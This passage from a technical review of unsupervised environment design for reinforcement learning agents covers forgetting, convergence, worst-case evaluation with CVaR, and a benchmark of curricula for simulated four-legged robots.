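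The researchers saved the network each time it first solved 95 per cent of the puzzles with a given number of boxes, and tested every saved network on 500 random puzzles of each size from 2 to 16 boxes. As the networks learned larger puzzles, their success on small ones gradually fell. Their skills still carried over to harder puzzles, since the network that had learned 13-box puzzles could already solve the full puzzle.

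One likely reason is that Feng and colleagues trained the network only on data from the current round, while similar systems also keep older games in memory. They also found that the final network was worse than the 8-box network at choosing moves in 8-box puzzles with randomly placed boxes. The final network's move choices no longer focused the search well enough to find a solution.

### Can the teacher adapt when the student starts again?

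A teacher also has to detect when the student has lost a skill. Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021) tested this in *TeachMyAgent* by training a two-legged walker on courses with stumps for 20 million steps and erasing everything it had learned, including its stored experience, after every 7 million. The table shows the percentage of 100 test courses that the students mastered, averaged over 32 runs. The teachers had information about which courses were easy, and those that needed a definition of success were given one.

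| Teacher | Without resets | With two resets |
|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 49 | 43 |
| ADR | 43 | 40 |
| GoalGAN | 52 | 23 |
| SPDL | 34 | 13 |

A teacher that chose courses at random reached 28 per cent with resets. Some loss was inevitable because the students had only 6 million steps left after the second reset.

ADR starts with an easy course and widens the range as the student improves, while ALP-GMM follows changes in the student's returns. Under both methods, students soon regained their earlier performance after a reset. GoalGAN trains a network to generate courses like those in a stored set of medium-difficulty courses. After a reset, those courses are too hard, but GoalGAN continues to imitate them. SPDL gradually moves from easy courses towards a fixed target range and has trouble moving back. Romac and colleagues also note that SPDL's target range didn't match the test courses well,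 which probably explains its low score without resets.

A full reset is much more drastic than ordinary forgetting, so these results mainly show which teachers can go back to easier levels. The experiments didn't include PLR, but scores in its buffer can go out of date in a similar way.

### Returning to old levels

PLR's replay formula gives extra weight to levels the student hasn't played for a long time. With the usual maze settings, each of the 4,000 stored levels comes up for this reason about once every 13,000 replays on average. The student then gets some practice at the level, and the program updates the level's score.

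Whether the student gets more practice on a forgotten level depends on which score ranks the levels. If the student can no longer solve the level at all, positive value loss and learnability are both zero, so the level goes back to the bottom of the ranking, while MaxMC stays high. None of these scores helps if the level has already left the buffer.

There is little direct evidence that this part of the formula prevents forgetting. PLR needed it to beat uniform sampling on Procgen, but that experiment measured scores on new levels. Monette and colleagues gave it the same weight in all their PLR runs, so their results don't show its effect either.

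PATH, which Liu and Chen introduced in 2026, returns to early levels more deliberately. It trains the student along paths that start with an easy level, such as an empty room, and gradually add obstacles. In its second phase, 10 to 20 per cent of rounds add new starting levels to the buffer. If the student still does well on a level, the program moves straight on to a harder one, so checking an old skill takes little training time. Otherwise, the student gets more practice on that level.

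The new paths usually contain different levels from the old ones, so PATH checks similar levels instead of the exact ones the student solved before. Its standard can also be lenient. On the walker, the program moves on at a return of 150, though Liu and Chen count a course as solved only at 230. A student could therefore drop from 240 to 160 on a course without getting extra practice.

After 20,000 updates, PATH's agents had an average return of 246 over six types of walker terrain, compared with 152 for ACCEL's. But Liu and Chen didn't measure forgetting or test PATH without the added starting levels. In their main maze experiment, PATH did so well in its first phase that it never reached the second. The first phase also restarts finished paths from easy levels, so it may have provided some of the same protection against forgetting.

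### Keeping old opponents

When the student's opponent also learns, the student can forget how to beat an earlier opponent, so a record of levels isn't enough. MAESTRO therefore keeps frozen copies of past students as co-players. In the two-door example, this would be like testing each new policy against both the teacher that hides the goal on the left and the one that hides it on the right.

MAESTRO outperformed self-play, which is consistent with the idea that old opponents help. But MAESTRO also chose levels differently, which could explain some of the advantage, and the experiments didn't measure whether agents started losing again to opponents they had already beaten.

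### Protecting important weights

Another approach is to limit how much new training can change the network. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight is for earlier tasks and adds a penalty for changing it:

new loss + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Here Fᵢ is the importance of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse this method mathematically. They assume that each task has a single best setting of the weights, which differs between tasks, and that a task's loss grows with the square of the distance from its best setting. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, with a loss of ½(w − 1)² on an easy task and (w − 2)² on a hard one. Training on the easy task and then fully on the hard one moves w from 1 to 2,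 which raises the easy loss from 0 to 0.5. If the model instead minimises the sum of the two losses, as EWC does here at full strength, w ends at about 1.67. The easy loss is then 0.22 and the hard loss 0.11.

The paper concludes that a curriculum of this kind always causes some forgetting. That follows from the assumptions, but a large neural network may have many settings that solve both tasks. The paper also states that EWC can reduce forgetting to zero if λ is right. This doesn't follow. If the best settings differ, no single setting has zero loss on every task, so EWC can only find a better compromise.

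Yang and colleagues trained three language models on three sets of mathematics problems, from easy to hard. They measured accuracy on each difficulty level right after the model had trained on it and again at the end of training. The table shows the relative change in average accuracy for one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one set, MATH.

| Method | Change in accuracy by the end |
|---|---|
| Ordinary curriculum | −2.4% |
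| Replay of 100 problems from the previous level | −5.0% |
| EWC | +0.3% |
| IV-EWC | +0.8% |

IV-EWC, the paper's own version of EWC, estimates the importance of each weight from a growing set of especially influential problems and weakens the penalty as the curriculum advances. With IV-EWC, accuracy on earlier levels improved on average in all nine combinations of model and problem set. Ordinary EWC reduced forgetting in six of the nine, while random replay increased it in seven.

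The model replayed problems only from the level just before, so these results don't show that replay is bad in general. In a separate test, keeping problems from all earlier levels reduced forgetting by about a third on average compared with replaying only the previous level. Yang and colleagues also used a few clearly separated stages, but UED has no obvious point at which one task ends and the program should save the old weights, so someone would have to choose one.

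### Can UED be made to converge?

Even if the student never forgets anything, it may cycle with the teacher and never reach the equilibrium that the minimax-regret guarantee requires. Monette and colleagues make this easier to analyse by replacing the level-building teacher with a list of probabilities over a fixed set of levels. Training then becomes the problem

min over x of max over y of [ Σᵢ yᵢ s(π_x, θᵢ) + αH(y) ], with H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

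where x stands for the student's network weights, yᵢ is the probability of level θᵢ, and s is the score, such as regret. H is the entropy, which is largest when all levels are equally likely, and α sets how much it counts.

Without the entropy term, the teacher does best by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring level, so it can jump from one level to another, as in the two-door example. The entropy term makes the best probabilities proportional to exp(sᵢ/α), so they change gradually. If the student goes left 60 per cent of the time and α is 0.5, the teacher's best choice is to put the goal on the right in 60 per cent of levels instead of all of them. This nudges the student back towards going left half the time. At that point both levels are equally likely, and neither the teacher nor the student gains by changing.

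Monette and colleagues prove that their method, NCC, eventually finds a policy that small changes to its weights can hardly improve, even when the teacher responds as well as it can. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The set of levels is finite and never changes, episodes have a maximum length, and rewards are bounded.
- The policy changes smoothly with the network's weights and gives every action at least a small probability.
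- Every level keeps at least a small probability.
- The score is regret or negative return, so the teacher gains exactly what the student loses.
- Both sides learn by simple gradient steps from large enough samples, and the teacher learns much faster than the student.

The proof limits how many steps this takes, but the limit can grow by a factor of 16 when the required precision doubles. The proof also covers only the best policy found during training. The last policy could be worse, and Monette and colleagues leave a guarantee for it to future work. The result therefore doesn't rule out losing a good policy later in training, though saving checkpoints would make it possible to go back. Even the best policy may have high regret if improving it would take a large change to the weights.

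Assuming every level keeps some probability of being sampled, no level ever drops out of training completely, which helps against forgetting. NCC also rescores every stored level in each round, so it can detect that the agent has gotten worse at a level without waiting for that level to be replayed.

Most of the experiments used a version of NCC that departs from the theory. It uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with an adaptive optimiser, usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones, and sometimes uses learnability as the score. Monette and colleagues made such changes because following the theory strictly led to worse results. The proof therefore doesn't cover the version that did well in mazes and XLand-MiniGrid. In Craftax, NCC did about as well as SFL when both used the same score for graded rewards. These experiments didn't test whether NCC's students could still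 solve earlier levels.

### A table for finding lost fixes

A simple regression test can show which fixes last:

1. At regular intervals during training, save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the student.
2. Search for solvable levels that this checkpoint fails, and save them as a set.
3. After training, run every checkpoint on every set, with several attempts per level.

The invented example below has four checkpoints, A to D, and 100 levels in each set. Each entry is the number of levels that the checkpoint solves.

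| Set of levels | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of A | 0 | 90 | 85 | 30 |
| Failures of B | 40 | 0 | 80 | 85 |
| Failures of C | 10 | 15 | 0 | 90 |
| Failures of D | 60 | 70 | 80 | 0 |

The first row shows that training fixed most of A's failures by checkpoint B, but most of them had returned by D. A row such as 0, 90, 5, 90 would suggest cycling. In the last row, C solves 80 of the levels that D fails, so at least 80 of D's 100 failures are relocated. Testing D only on the failures of B and C would have missed this, because D does well on them.

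Luck can distort the table. If a student solves a level half the time, a single failed attempt may put that level in the set. The student may then solve it on the next attempt and seem to have improved without any training. It is therefore best to select levels using several attempts, then retest every checkpoint, including the one that failed, with new attempts. It also helps to save a set of levels that each checkpoint solves reliably, because the student may lose skills that no set of failures tested.

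The test takes fairly little compute. Running ten checkpoints on ten sets of 100 levels, with ten attempts per level, takes 100,000 episodes. In mazes with a limit of 250 steps per episode, that is at most 25 million steps, a tenth of a typical training run.

Feng and colleagues came close to such a table by testing saved networks on every puzzle size, though they grouped puzzles by size instead of by which network failed them. UED papers seldom report anything similar. Liu and Chen plot average returns on each type of walker terrain during training, but averages can hide losses on individual courses. The ACCEL paper's test of saved students covered only families of levels still in the buffer at the end. Without results for individual levels, it is impossible to tell whether the late ups and downs in Cho and colleagues' longer runs came from forgetting, cycling or chance.

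## How should agents be tested on their worst environments?

A robust agent should succeed on every solvable level, but most tests report its average success. An agent that fails each level 3 per cent of the time averages 97 per cent, and so does one that always fails 3 levels in every 100 and always solves the rest. The average doesn't show that only the second agent has levels it can't handle.

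UED researchers usually also test agents on a few hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of mazes is arbitrary, so scores on them don't represent general performance. These mazes also don't test UED's central claim, that its agents can cope with the worst solvable levels, because designers pick mazes that look hard to people, and a particular agent may fail on different ones.

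Recent work still often reports averages. *PACE* summarises its maze results with an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and an optimality gap, which averages how far the scores fall short of a target. Discarding the extremes prevents a few unusual results from distorting a comparison between methods, but it also leaves out the worst failures.

### Measuring success on the worst levels

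Rutherford and colleagues instead use CVaR (conditional value at risk), a measure from finance. Here it is the average success rate on the worst α per cent of levels. Suppose that a test has N levels, and sort the agent's success rates on them from lowest to highest, p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍N₎. With k = αN/100,

CVaR_α = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ p₍ᵢ₎

When α is 100, this is the ordinary average. As α shrinks, it approaches the success rate on the single worst level. The two agents from the start of this section have the same average but very different CVaRs:

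| Agent | All levels | Worst 10% | Worst 3% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails any level 3% of the time | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Always fails 3 levels in 100 | 97% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The true success rates are unknown, so the test has to estimate them. Rutherford and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels and keep only solvable ones, drawing more until there are 10,000.
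2. Run the agent for ten episodes on each level.
3. Pick the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels.
5. Report the average success rate from the new episodes only.

They repeat this for every training run of a method and report the mean and standard error. Each agent has its own worst levels, so no agent benefits from a test that happens to suit it. Running ten more episodes on each of the worst 1 per cent of levels would add only 1,000 episodes to the 100,000 in step 2.

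### Similar averages, different worst levels

The test made the most difference in JaxNav, the simulator where a wheeled robot has to reach a goal. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success rates over the 10,000 levels. On the worst levels, agents trained with SFL, which favours levels that the student solves about half the time, did clearly better over a wide range of α.

Rutherford and colleagues also published counts of levels by success rate, averaged over ten training runs. The table sums these counts for four methods. The versions of PLR and ACCEL shown use the MaxMC score and also learn from new levels.

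| Method | Levels solved at least 90% of the time | Levels solved less than 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 9,386 | 179 |
| PLR | 9,625 | 91 |
| ACCEL | 9,459 | 85 |
| SFL | 9,797 | 28 |

The share of levels that agents solved reliably differed by only about 4 percentage points between the methods, but the number of levels they nearly always failed was more than six times as high with domain randomisation as with SFL.

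In MiniGrid, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL did significantly better than the others on the worst of the random ones. This advantage depended on how hard the random levels were. When the test mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60, all the methods performed very similarly, with the robust versions of PLR and ACCEL slightly ahead at low α. In JaxNav, SFL kept a significant lead even when the maximum wall density was halved, probably because steering around a few obstacles is already difficult there. A CVaR result is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test levels.

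In XLand-MiniGrid, SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation on the worst levels and in average return. Success rates over all levels were below 30 per cent, so there was plenty of room for methods to differ on the average. When Monette and colleagues used the same test in XLand-MiniGrid and Craftax, their results on the worst levels roughly matched their ordinary results. CVaR seems most informative when average success rates are close to 100 per cent. When agents fail most levels, a small α may give zero for every method, and a larger value such as 25 per cent is more useful.

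### Why the worst levels need new episodes

Step 4 is necessary because some levels look bad only through bad luck. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, demonstrate this with a simulation of 2,000 levels. The agent's true success rate is 0.5 on every level, so its true CVaR is 0.5 at any α. Each level gets four episodes, and the number of successes follows the binomial distribution:

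| Successes out of 4 | Probability | Expected number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 125 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 500 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 750 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 500 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 125 |

The worst quarter consists of 500 levels. It contains all 125 levels with no successes and 375 of those with one, so its apparent success rate is

(125 × 0 + 375 × 0.25) / 500 ≈ 0.19

The agent seems to have serious weaknesses, although every level is equally hard for it. Running more episodes reduces this selection bias, while using a smaller α increases it. With ten episodes per level, the same agent would score about 9 per cent on its apparent worst 1 per cent of levels. Even an agent that succeeds 97 per cent of the time on every level would seem to drop to about 77 per cent.

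New episodes remove the bias because their luck is independent of the luck that led to the selection. Level i, with a true success rate of pᵢ, has an expected result of pᵢ in the new episodes, however badly the earlier ones went. The average over the selected levels is therefore 0.5 in expectation, and Gilewicz and colleagues got 0.49 in their simulation. Their method, called cross-fitting, runs every level in two separate passes, ranks the levels on one pass and scores them on the other, then swaps the passes and averages the two results. It uses every episode for both ranking and scoring, whereas Rutherford and colleagues save time by rerunning only the selected levels.

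The new episodes give a fair score for the selected levels, but a smaller error remains in the opposite direction. It makes the agent look a little better than it is, because the agent was merely unlucky on some of those levels, and they don't belong among the worst. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 0.4 on half the levels and 0.6 on the other half, so the true CVaR at 25 per cent is 0.4. With four episodes per level for selection, about a quarter of the selected levels come from the easier half, so the new episodes give about 0.45. Scoring on the original episodes would give 0.17. Running more episodes before selecting the levels reduces the remaining error.

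### Comparing two agents level by level

Two agents can have the same CVaR and fail on completely different levels. An experimenter can check for this by running both on the same levels and comparing their success rates on each one. Rutherford and colleagues sort the levels into a 10 × 10 grid, with one agent's success rate on each axis. Levels away from the diagonal lie mostly on one side of it if one agent is better nearly everywhere, and on both sides if each agent is better on some levels.

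In single-robot JaxNav, SFL and domain randomisation both solved the same 9,355 levels at least 90 per cent of the time. SFL alone reached that rate on another 442 levels, and domain randomisation alone on 31. SFL's agents nearly always failed 28 levels, and domain randomisation's agents also nearly always failed 27 of those. SFL therefore had far fewer failures, and domain randomisation avoided almost none of them.

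The grid that compares SFL with the version that used 1 − p as its score looks very different. The two versions nearly always failed 28 and 37 levels, with only one in common. Throughout the grid, one version's success rate on a level has almost no relation to the other's, which is odd for similar agents on levels of very different difficulty. This would be expected if the two sets of results came from different levels or listed them in a different order, so the small overlap may not mean that changing the score moved almost all the failures to other levels. Anyone making such a comparison should first check that the levels match.

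Chance also produces differences between agents. If two identical agents each succeed half the time on a level and get four episodes, their measured success rates will differ by 27 percentage points on average. With 40 episodes each, the expected gap is about 9 points. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore calculate a noise reference. For each level, they take the average of the two measured success rates and work out how far apart two agents with that same true rate would appear by chance. They then average this over all levels:

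| Difference in average success | Average gap per level | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Close to the noise reference | The agents perform alike on each level |
| Near zero | Well above the noise reference | Each agent is better on different levels |
| Large | Well above the noise reference | One agent is better overall, but may still be worse on some levels |

Both studies pool several training runs before comparing methods. A pooled success rate of 50 per cent on a level could mean that every agent succeeds half the time, or that half the agents always succeed and the rest always fail. Someone planning to deploy one agent needs that agent's own results. Comparing one agent in the same way before and after further training would show directly whether its failures had moved to other levels.

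### Raising one hazard until the agent fails

Random levels mix many difficulties, so a low score on them doesn't reveal what the agent finds hard. Gilewicz and colleagues also test four-legged robots on one hazard at a time:

1. Start with flat ground and choose one feature, such as the height of upward stairs.
2. Set it to six evenly spaced sizes, up to the largest in the level space.
3. Run the robot on 64 levels of each size.
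4. Find the largest size at which it still succeeds half the time, interpolating between the sizes tested.

For example, if a robot climbs 3 cm stairs in 70 per cent of attempts and 4 cm stairs in 30 per cent, its limit is about 3.5 cm. The researchers call the set of limits a capability envelope. An envelope is easier to act on than a CVaR, because an operator can measure the stairs in a building. But a robot at its limit falls or gets stuck half the time, so most uses would need a stricter threshold, such as 99 per cent, and more test levels at each stair size to measure it.

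If the robot still succeeds at the largest size tested, its real limit is unknown. On one of the five robots, nearly every training method reached the end of the range for rough ground, so only other hazards could distinguish the methods. The test also misses failures that occur only when hazards are combined. A robot may manage a slope and a gap separately but fall when the gap is on the slope.

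### What a perfect score still allows

Suppose that an agent makes one attempt at each of 10,000 random levels and never fails. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^10,000. The largest q that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − q)^10,000 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The agent could therefore still fail about 3 times in 10,000, or 300 times in a million uses. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about 3 million levels without a failure. Extra episodes on the same levels don't help much, because they can't reveal problems on levels that weren't sampled.

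The limit also applies only if the levels the agent meets in use come from the same distribution as the test levels. If a certain arrangement of walls appears in one random maze in a million, a test of 10,000 mazes has about a 1 per cent chance of including it, yet the arrangement may be common in real buildings. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in training, since random generation may rarely produce even a valid level when the level space is vast. A search that keeps altering levels on which the agent does badly, as MADRID does for football positions, could find rare arrangements that cause failures much sooner. So could an adversary trained against the finished agent, and hand-designed mazes are also useful. But failures found in these ways don't show how often the agent would fail in use.

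The test also needs a way to remove impossible levels. If 2 per cent of the levels are impossible and stay in the test, every agent scores zero on its worst 1 per cent. In a maze, a path search can identify the impossible levels. For four robots in JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues checked that each robot had a path to its goal, but this doesn't guarantee that all four can get there without blocking one another. No such check exists for rough terrain. Gilewicz and colleagues count a terrain as solvable if any agent from any of their training runs succeeded on it, and they score the agents on separate episodes. This leaves out solvable terrains that every agent failed, which may be the most important ones. The set can also change when someone adds an agent to the comparison.

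Finally, success rate is an imperfect measure of regret. An agent that reaches every goal slowly has a success rate of 1 but may have high regret. An agent with a low success rate may also have no room to improve, if the outcome depends on chance or the regret is irreducible, as in the T-mazes. Where a program can compute the best possible return, as in MiniGrid, the same procedure can select and rerun the levels with the highest regret.

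### A reporting checklist

A report on an agent's robustness should include:

- how the test levels were generated, how many there were and how impossible ones were removed
- average success and CVaR at several values of α, such as 1, 10 and 25 per cent
- the number of episodes per level, with final scores from episodes that played no part in selecting the levels
- results for each training run, including the worst
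- level-by-level gains and losses against the previous agent or a simple baseline, with the gap expected by chance
- the limit for each hazard, marked wherever the agent reached the end of the range
- failures found by search or on hand-designed levels, listed separately from those on random levels
- the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, especially if the agent never failed

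## Do adaptive or more varied curricula beat simpler training?

An adaptive curriculum needs extra components, such as a level buffer, a score or a trained teacher, so it is worth using only if it beats simple alternatives such as random or easy levels. In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues tested this with 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. They trained five agents for each combination, 350 in all.

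The robots were Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, which was built at a university in Wrocław. Eight numbers describe each terrain, including its slope, the height of its stairs and blocks, and the width of its gaps. The agent can't see the terrain, so it has to feel its way. It succeeds if it ends up far enough from where it started without falling.

The researchers adjust a terrain's difficulty by shrinking its features. At difficulty 0.25, a terrain with 4 cm stairs has 1 cm stairs instead. The 14 curricula fall into five families:

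- **Domain randomisation.** One version uses terrains at full difficulty. Two simpler controls use terrains at difficulty 0.1 (DR-easy) or at a random difficulty between 0 and 1 (DR-mixed).
- **Terrain-CL.** This adapts a curriculum that is standard for legged robots. Groups of 32 simulated robots each practise on one terrain. The terrain gets harder if at least half of the group succeed and easier if they cover less than half the distance they should.
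- **Replay.** Robust PLR uses positive value loss as its score. A second version uses learnability.
- **ACCEL.** The researchers tested the original and three variants.
- **PAIRED.** They also tested the original and three variants of this method.

Each agent was tested on random terrains at difficulty 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and on a held-out set of seven terrain types, such as regular stairs and waves. These four tests for each of five robots make 20 comparisons. In each comparison, the "top group" contains the method with the best average and every method that wasn't significantly worse. The table shows success rates at difficulty 0.25 for eight of the methods.

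| Curriculum | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot | Top groups out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 85% | 35% | 20% | 21% | 15% | 0 |
| DR-easy | 90% | 62% | 33% | 60% | 14% | 4 |
| DR-mixed | 90% | 61% | 26% | 36% | 16% | 7 |
| Terrain-CL | 88% | 62% | 34% | 60% | 17% | 13 |
| Robust PLR | 87% | 46% | 24% | 34% | 14% | 0 |
| PLR with learnability | 86% | 45% | 22% | 31% | 17% | 5 |
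| ACCEL | 91% | 54% | 28% | 55% | 17% | 11 |
| PAIRED | 82% | 29% | 11% | 23% | 18% | 1 |

No method was in the top group every time. PAIRED was in it only on Spot, where all 14 methods were within 4 points of one another. The methods ranked similarly on the other four robots, but their order on Spot was unrelated to that ranking or partly reversed it. PAIRED with two-way cloning led every test on Spot but almost never succeeded on Go2.

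Erratic methods are also more likely to be in the top groups, because large differences between runs make it harder to show that a method is worse. On W01-TEK, the top group included PAIRED with two-way cloning, which averaged 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 26 points, but not DR-easy, which averaged 90 per cent with very little variation.

### Is it the adaptation or the easy levels?

ACCEL starts with terrains at difficulty 0.1, so it could beat domain randomisation just because it includes easy terrains. DR-easy controls for this by using the same easy terrains throughout training without adaptation. On every robot except Spot, it achieved 85 to 98 per cent of the best method's improvement over ordinary domain randomisation at difficulty 0.25. On Barkour, for example, domain randomisation reached 21 per cent, while DR-easy and the best adaptive method both reached about 60 per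 cent.

Training on easy terrains helped even on hard ones. At full difficulty on Go1, DR-easy succeeded 13 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for domain randomisation, which had trained on this kind of terrain. A robot that falls at once on nearly every terrain probably gets too little useful experience. Terrain-CL did best, at 19 per cent.

Adaptation made more difference on the held-out terrains:

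| Curriculum | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 53% | 30% | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| DR-easy | 55% | 39% | 24% | 28% | 8% |
| DR-mixed | 59% | 43% | 27% | 34% | 12% |
| Terrain-CL | 59% | 46% | 28% | 43% | 12% |
| Robust PLR | 55% | 38% | 24% | 37% | 10% |
| PLR with learnability | 56% | 41% | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| ACCEL | 58% | 45% | 33% | 38% | 17% |
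| PAIRED | 50% | 37% | 10% | 27% | 15% |

DR-mixed was the best non-adaptive method. It achieved most of the possible improvement on W01-TEK and Go1 but only about half on Go2 and Barkour. DR-easy did worse than DR-mixed on all five robots, so training only on easy terrains seems to prepare a robot less well for unfamiliar ones.

Terrain-CL, a simple adaptive curriculum with no level buffer or regret estimates, was in more top groups than any UED method. Its advantage over ACCEL isn't decisive, though. When Gilewicz and colleagues combined the held-out results from all five robots on a common scale, Terrain-CL, ACCEL and a version of PAIRED that edits stored terrains had nearly the same score.

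Comparing robust PLR with domain randomisation isolates the effect of choosing levels, since both draw from the same random terrains. At difficulty 0.25, robust PLR raised success from 35 to 46 per cent on Go1 and from 21 to 34 per cent on Barkour. It made no significant difference on the other three robots.

### Different methods fail on different hazards

The methods ranked much the same by success on the worst quarter of terrains, measured in two passes to avoid selection bias, as by average success. On Barkour at difficulty 0.25, Terrain-CL's success rate was 60 per cent on average and 52 per cent on the worst quarter, compared with 21 and 13 per cent for domain randomisation. The better methods therefore didn't raise their averages by doing worse on the hardest terrains.

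On W01-TEK, domain randomisation did as well on the worst quarter of terrains as on average. This may mean that no terrains at this difficulty were consistently hard for it, but four attempts per terrain are too few to identify the hardest ones reliably. Some failures have little to do with terrain. On Go1 and Go2, about 30 per cent of the steering commands turn the robot so much that even following them perfectly wouldn't take it far enough. Go1's best score of 64 per cent is therefore close to the maximum of about 70 per cent.

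Gilewicz and colleagues also compared every pair of methods on each terrain, using 40 attempts per terrain from five agents. The capability envelopes give the largest obstacles agents could handle half the time, and they help more in explaining the failures. The table shows these limits for Barkour, before scaling for the robot's size.

| Curriculum | Gap | Upward stair | Block | Random terrains solved | Held-out terrains solved |
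|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-easy | 1.5 cm | 3.5 cm | 3.0 cm | 60% | 28% |
| Terrain-CL | 1.4 cm | 3.9 cm | 3.7 cm | 60% | 43% |
| ACCEL | 1.0 cm | 3.5 cm | 3.5 cm | 55% | 38% |
| PLR with learnability | 0 cm | 4.4 cm | 4.0 cm | 31% | 45% |

PLR with learnability produced the best climbers, but they couldn't cross even the smallest gap tested. Nearly every random terrain has gaps, up to 1.5 cm wide at this difficulty, while only one of the seven held-out types does. This probably explains why the method did so much better on held-out terrains than on random ones. On Go1, too, the methods that handled wider gaps did better on random terrains. Choosing a curriculum by its results on random terrains alone would therefore mostly select for the ability to cross gaps.

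### Why rankings change between studies

In two-dimensional tasks, domain randomisation has done much better. Gilewicz and colleagues point out that two 2024 works, the JaxUED software library and the paper that introduced SFL, report it as a strong baseline. The range of levels is one likely reason for the difference. Gilewicz and colleagues set the terrain ranges to suit W01-TEK and used the same ranges, scaled for size, for the other robots.

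At full difficulty, the published success rates imply that at least one agent could solve about 98 per cent of terrains on W01-TEK but only about half on Go2. Domain randomisation came within 7 points of the best method on W01-TEK at difficulty 0.25, but was 29 points behind on Go1. Similarly, in the earlier maze experiments, domain randomisation caught up with replay once the random mazes had enough walls to be useful. A poorly chosen randomisation range can therefore make an adaptive method look better than it would against a well-tuned baseline.

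The ranking also depends on how researchers count training. Each student in the benchmark had the same number of simulated steps, but on Go1, ACCEL trained its student on only 786 million of its 1 billion steps and used the rest to score new terrains. Giving every student the same number of learning steps would have made ACCEL's training about a quarter longer. PAIRED needed another billion steps for its antagonist, which the budget didn't count, and took almost twice as long to run. On Go1 and Barkour, the agents were still improving when training stopped, so a longer experiment could change the order.

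Small design choices also affect results. A variant of ACCEL that makes features larger as it edits them had the highest success rate on W01-TEK's held-out terrains, but on Go2 it reached 26 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the original ACCEL. The learnability version of PLR isn't the full SFL method, so its results don't show how SFL would have done.

### Choosing levels that differ from one another

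A buffer of high-scoring levels can still fill up with near copies of one level. Once the student has learned from one copy, it may learn little from the others. Two related methods favour variety to prevent this.

The first is DIPLR (Diversity Induced Prioritized Level Replay), which Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, built on PLR. It compares levels by what the student does in them. POET's original novelty measure compares terrain settings, but two walker courses with the same settings can differ because of the random seed. DIPLR instead runs the current student on both levels and records each state and the action the student took there. It then calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of records:

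W(ρ₁, ρ₂) = ( min over ψ of E[d(x, y)^p] )^(1/p)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the distributions of states and actions on the two levels, and d is the distance between two records. ψ is a way of pairing the records from one level with those from the other, and the formula uses the pairing with the smallest average distance. For example, if the student visits positions 1, 2 and 3 on one level and 2, 3 and 4 on another, pairing them in order puts each pair 1 apart, so the distance between the levels is 1. If it visits 11, 12 and 13 on a third level, the distance from the first is 10.

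A level's diversity is its distance from the most similar level in the buffer. DIPLR ranks levels by diversity and by positive value loss, and replays them with probability

P = ρ × P_diversity + (1 − ρ) × P_regret

where the setting ρ controls how much diversity counts.

This measure can miss differences that the student never reaches. If the student falls at the first obstacle on two courses, the courses may look almost identical even if one continues with stairs and the other with gaps.

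On eight hand-designed mazes, DIPLR's interquartile mean was more than 20 per cent better than robust PLR's. DIPLR also beat robust PLR on all six walker terrains. A version that used diversity alone did at least as well as robust PLR in the mazes and better on five of the six terrains. This may be partly because positive value loss is a poor estimate of regret, as Rutherford and colleagues later found.

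The comparison left out ACCEL and didn't account for all of DIPLR's extra computation. Because the student changes as it learns, DIPLR reruns it on every stored level in each round to update the distances. With 100 stored levels and 250 steps per episode, that would add 25,000 steps per round. Every method had the same number of student updates, but that count excludes these steps.

### Choosing levels that are new to the student

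DIPLR compares a level only with others currently in the buffer, so it may count a level as different even if the student has already practised something similar. CENIE (Coverage-based Evaluation of Novelty In Environment) instead compares it with the student's recent training. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe how it works:

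1. It stores the states and actions from recent training, and discards the oldest ones as new ones arrive.
2. It fits a Gaussian mixture to them. This is a set of overlapping bell curves that gives a high probability density to familiar situations and a low one to unfamiliar ones.
3. It runs the student on a new level and calculates how unfamiliar the experience is on average.
4. It replays levels according to a weighted mix of novelty and estimated regret, as DIPLR does with diversity.

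For a level on which the student's states and actions are x₁ to x_T, the novelty is

−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ)

where p is the density from the mixture. If the density is 0.1 throughout one level and 0.001 throughout another, their novelty scores are about 2.3 and 6.9. Situations that the student hasn't met for a while drop out of the store and count as new again, which Teoh and colleagues expect to help against forgetting.

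Researchers added CENIE to robust PLR and ACCEL and trained five agents with each method, giving the agents with and without CENIE the same number of updates.

| Test | Robust PLR with CENIE | ACCEL with CENIE |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hand-designed mazes | Significantly better on 7 | Better on all 8 |
| 51 × 51 mazes | Nearly 50% solved, up from less than 10% | About the same as ACCEL alone |
| Six walker terrains | Better on 5, similar on 1 | Better on 5, equal on 1 |

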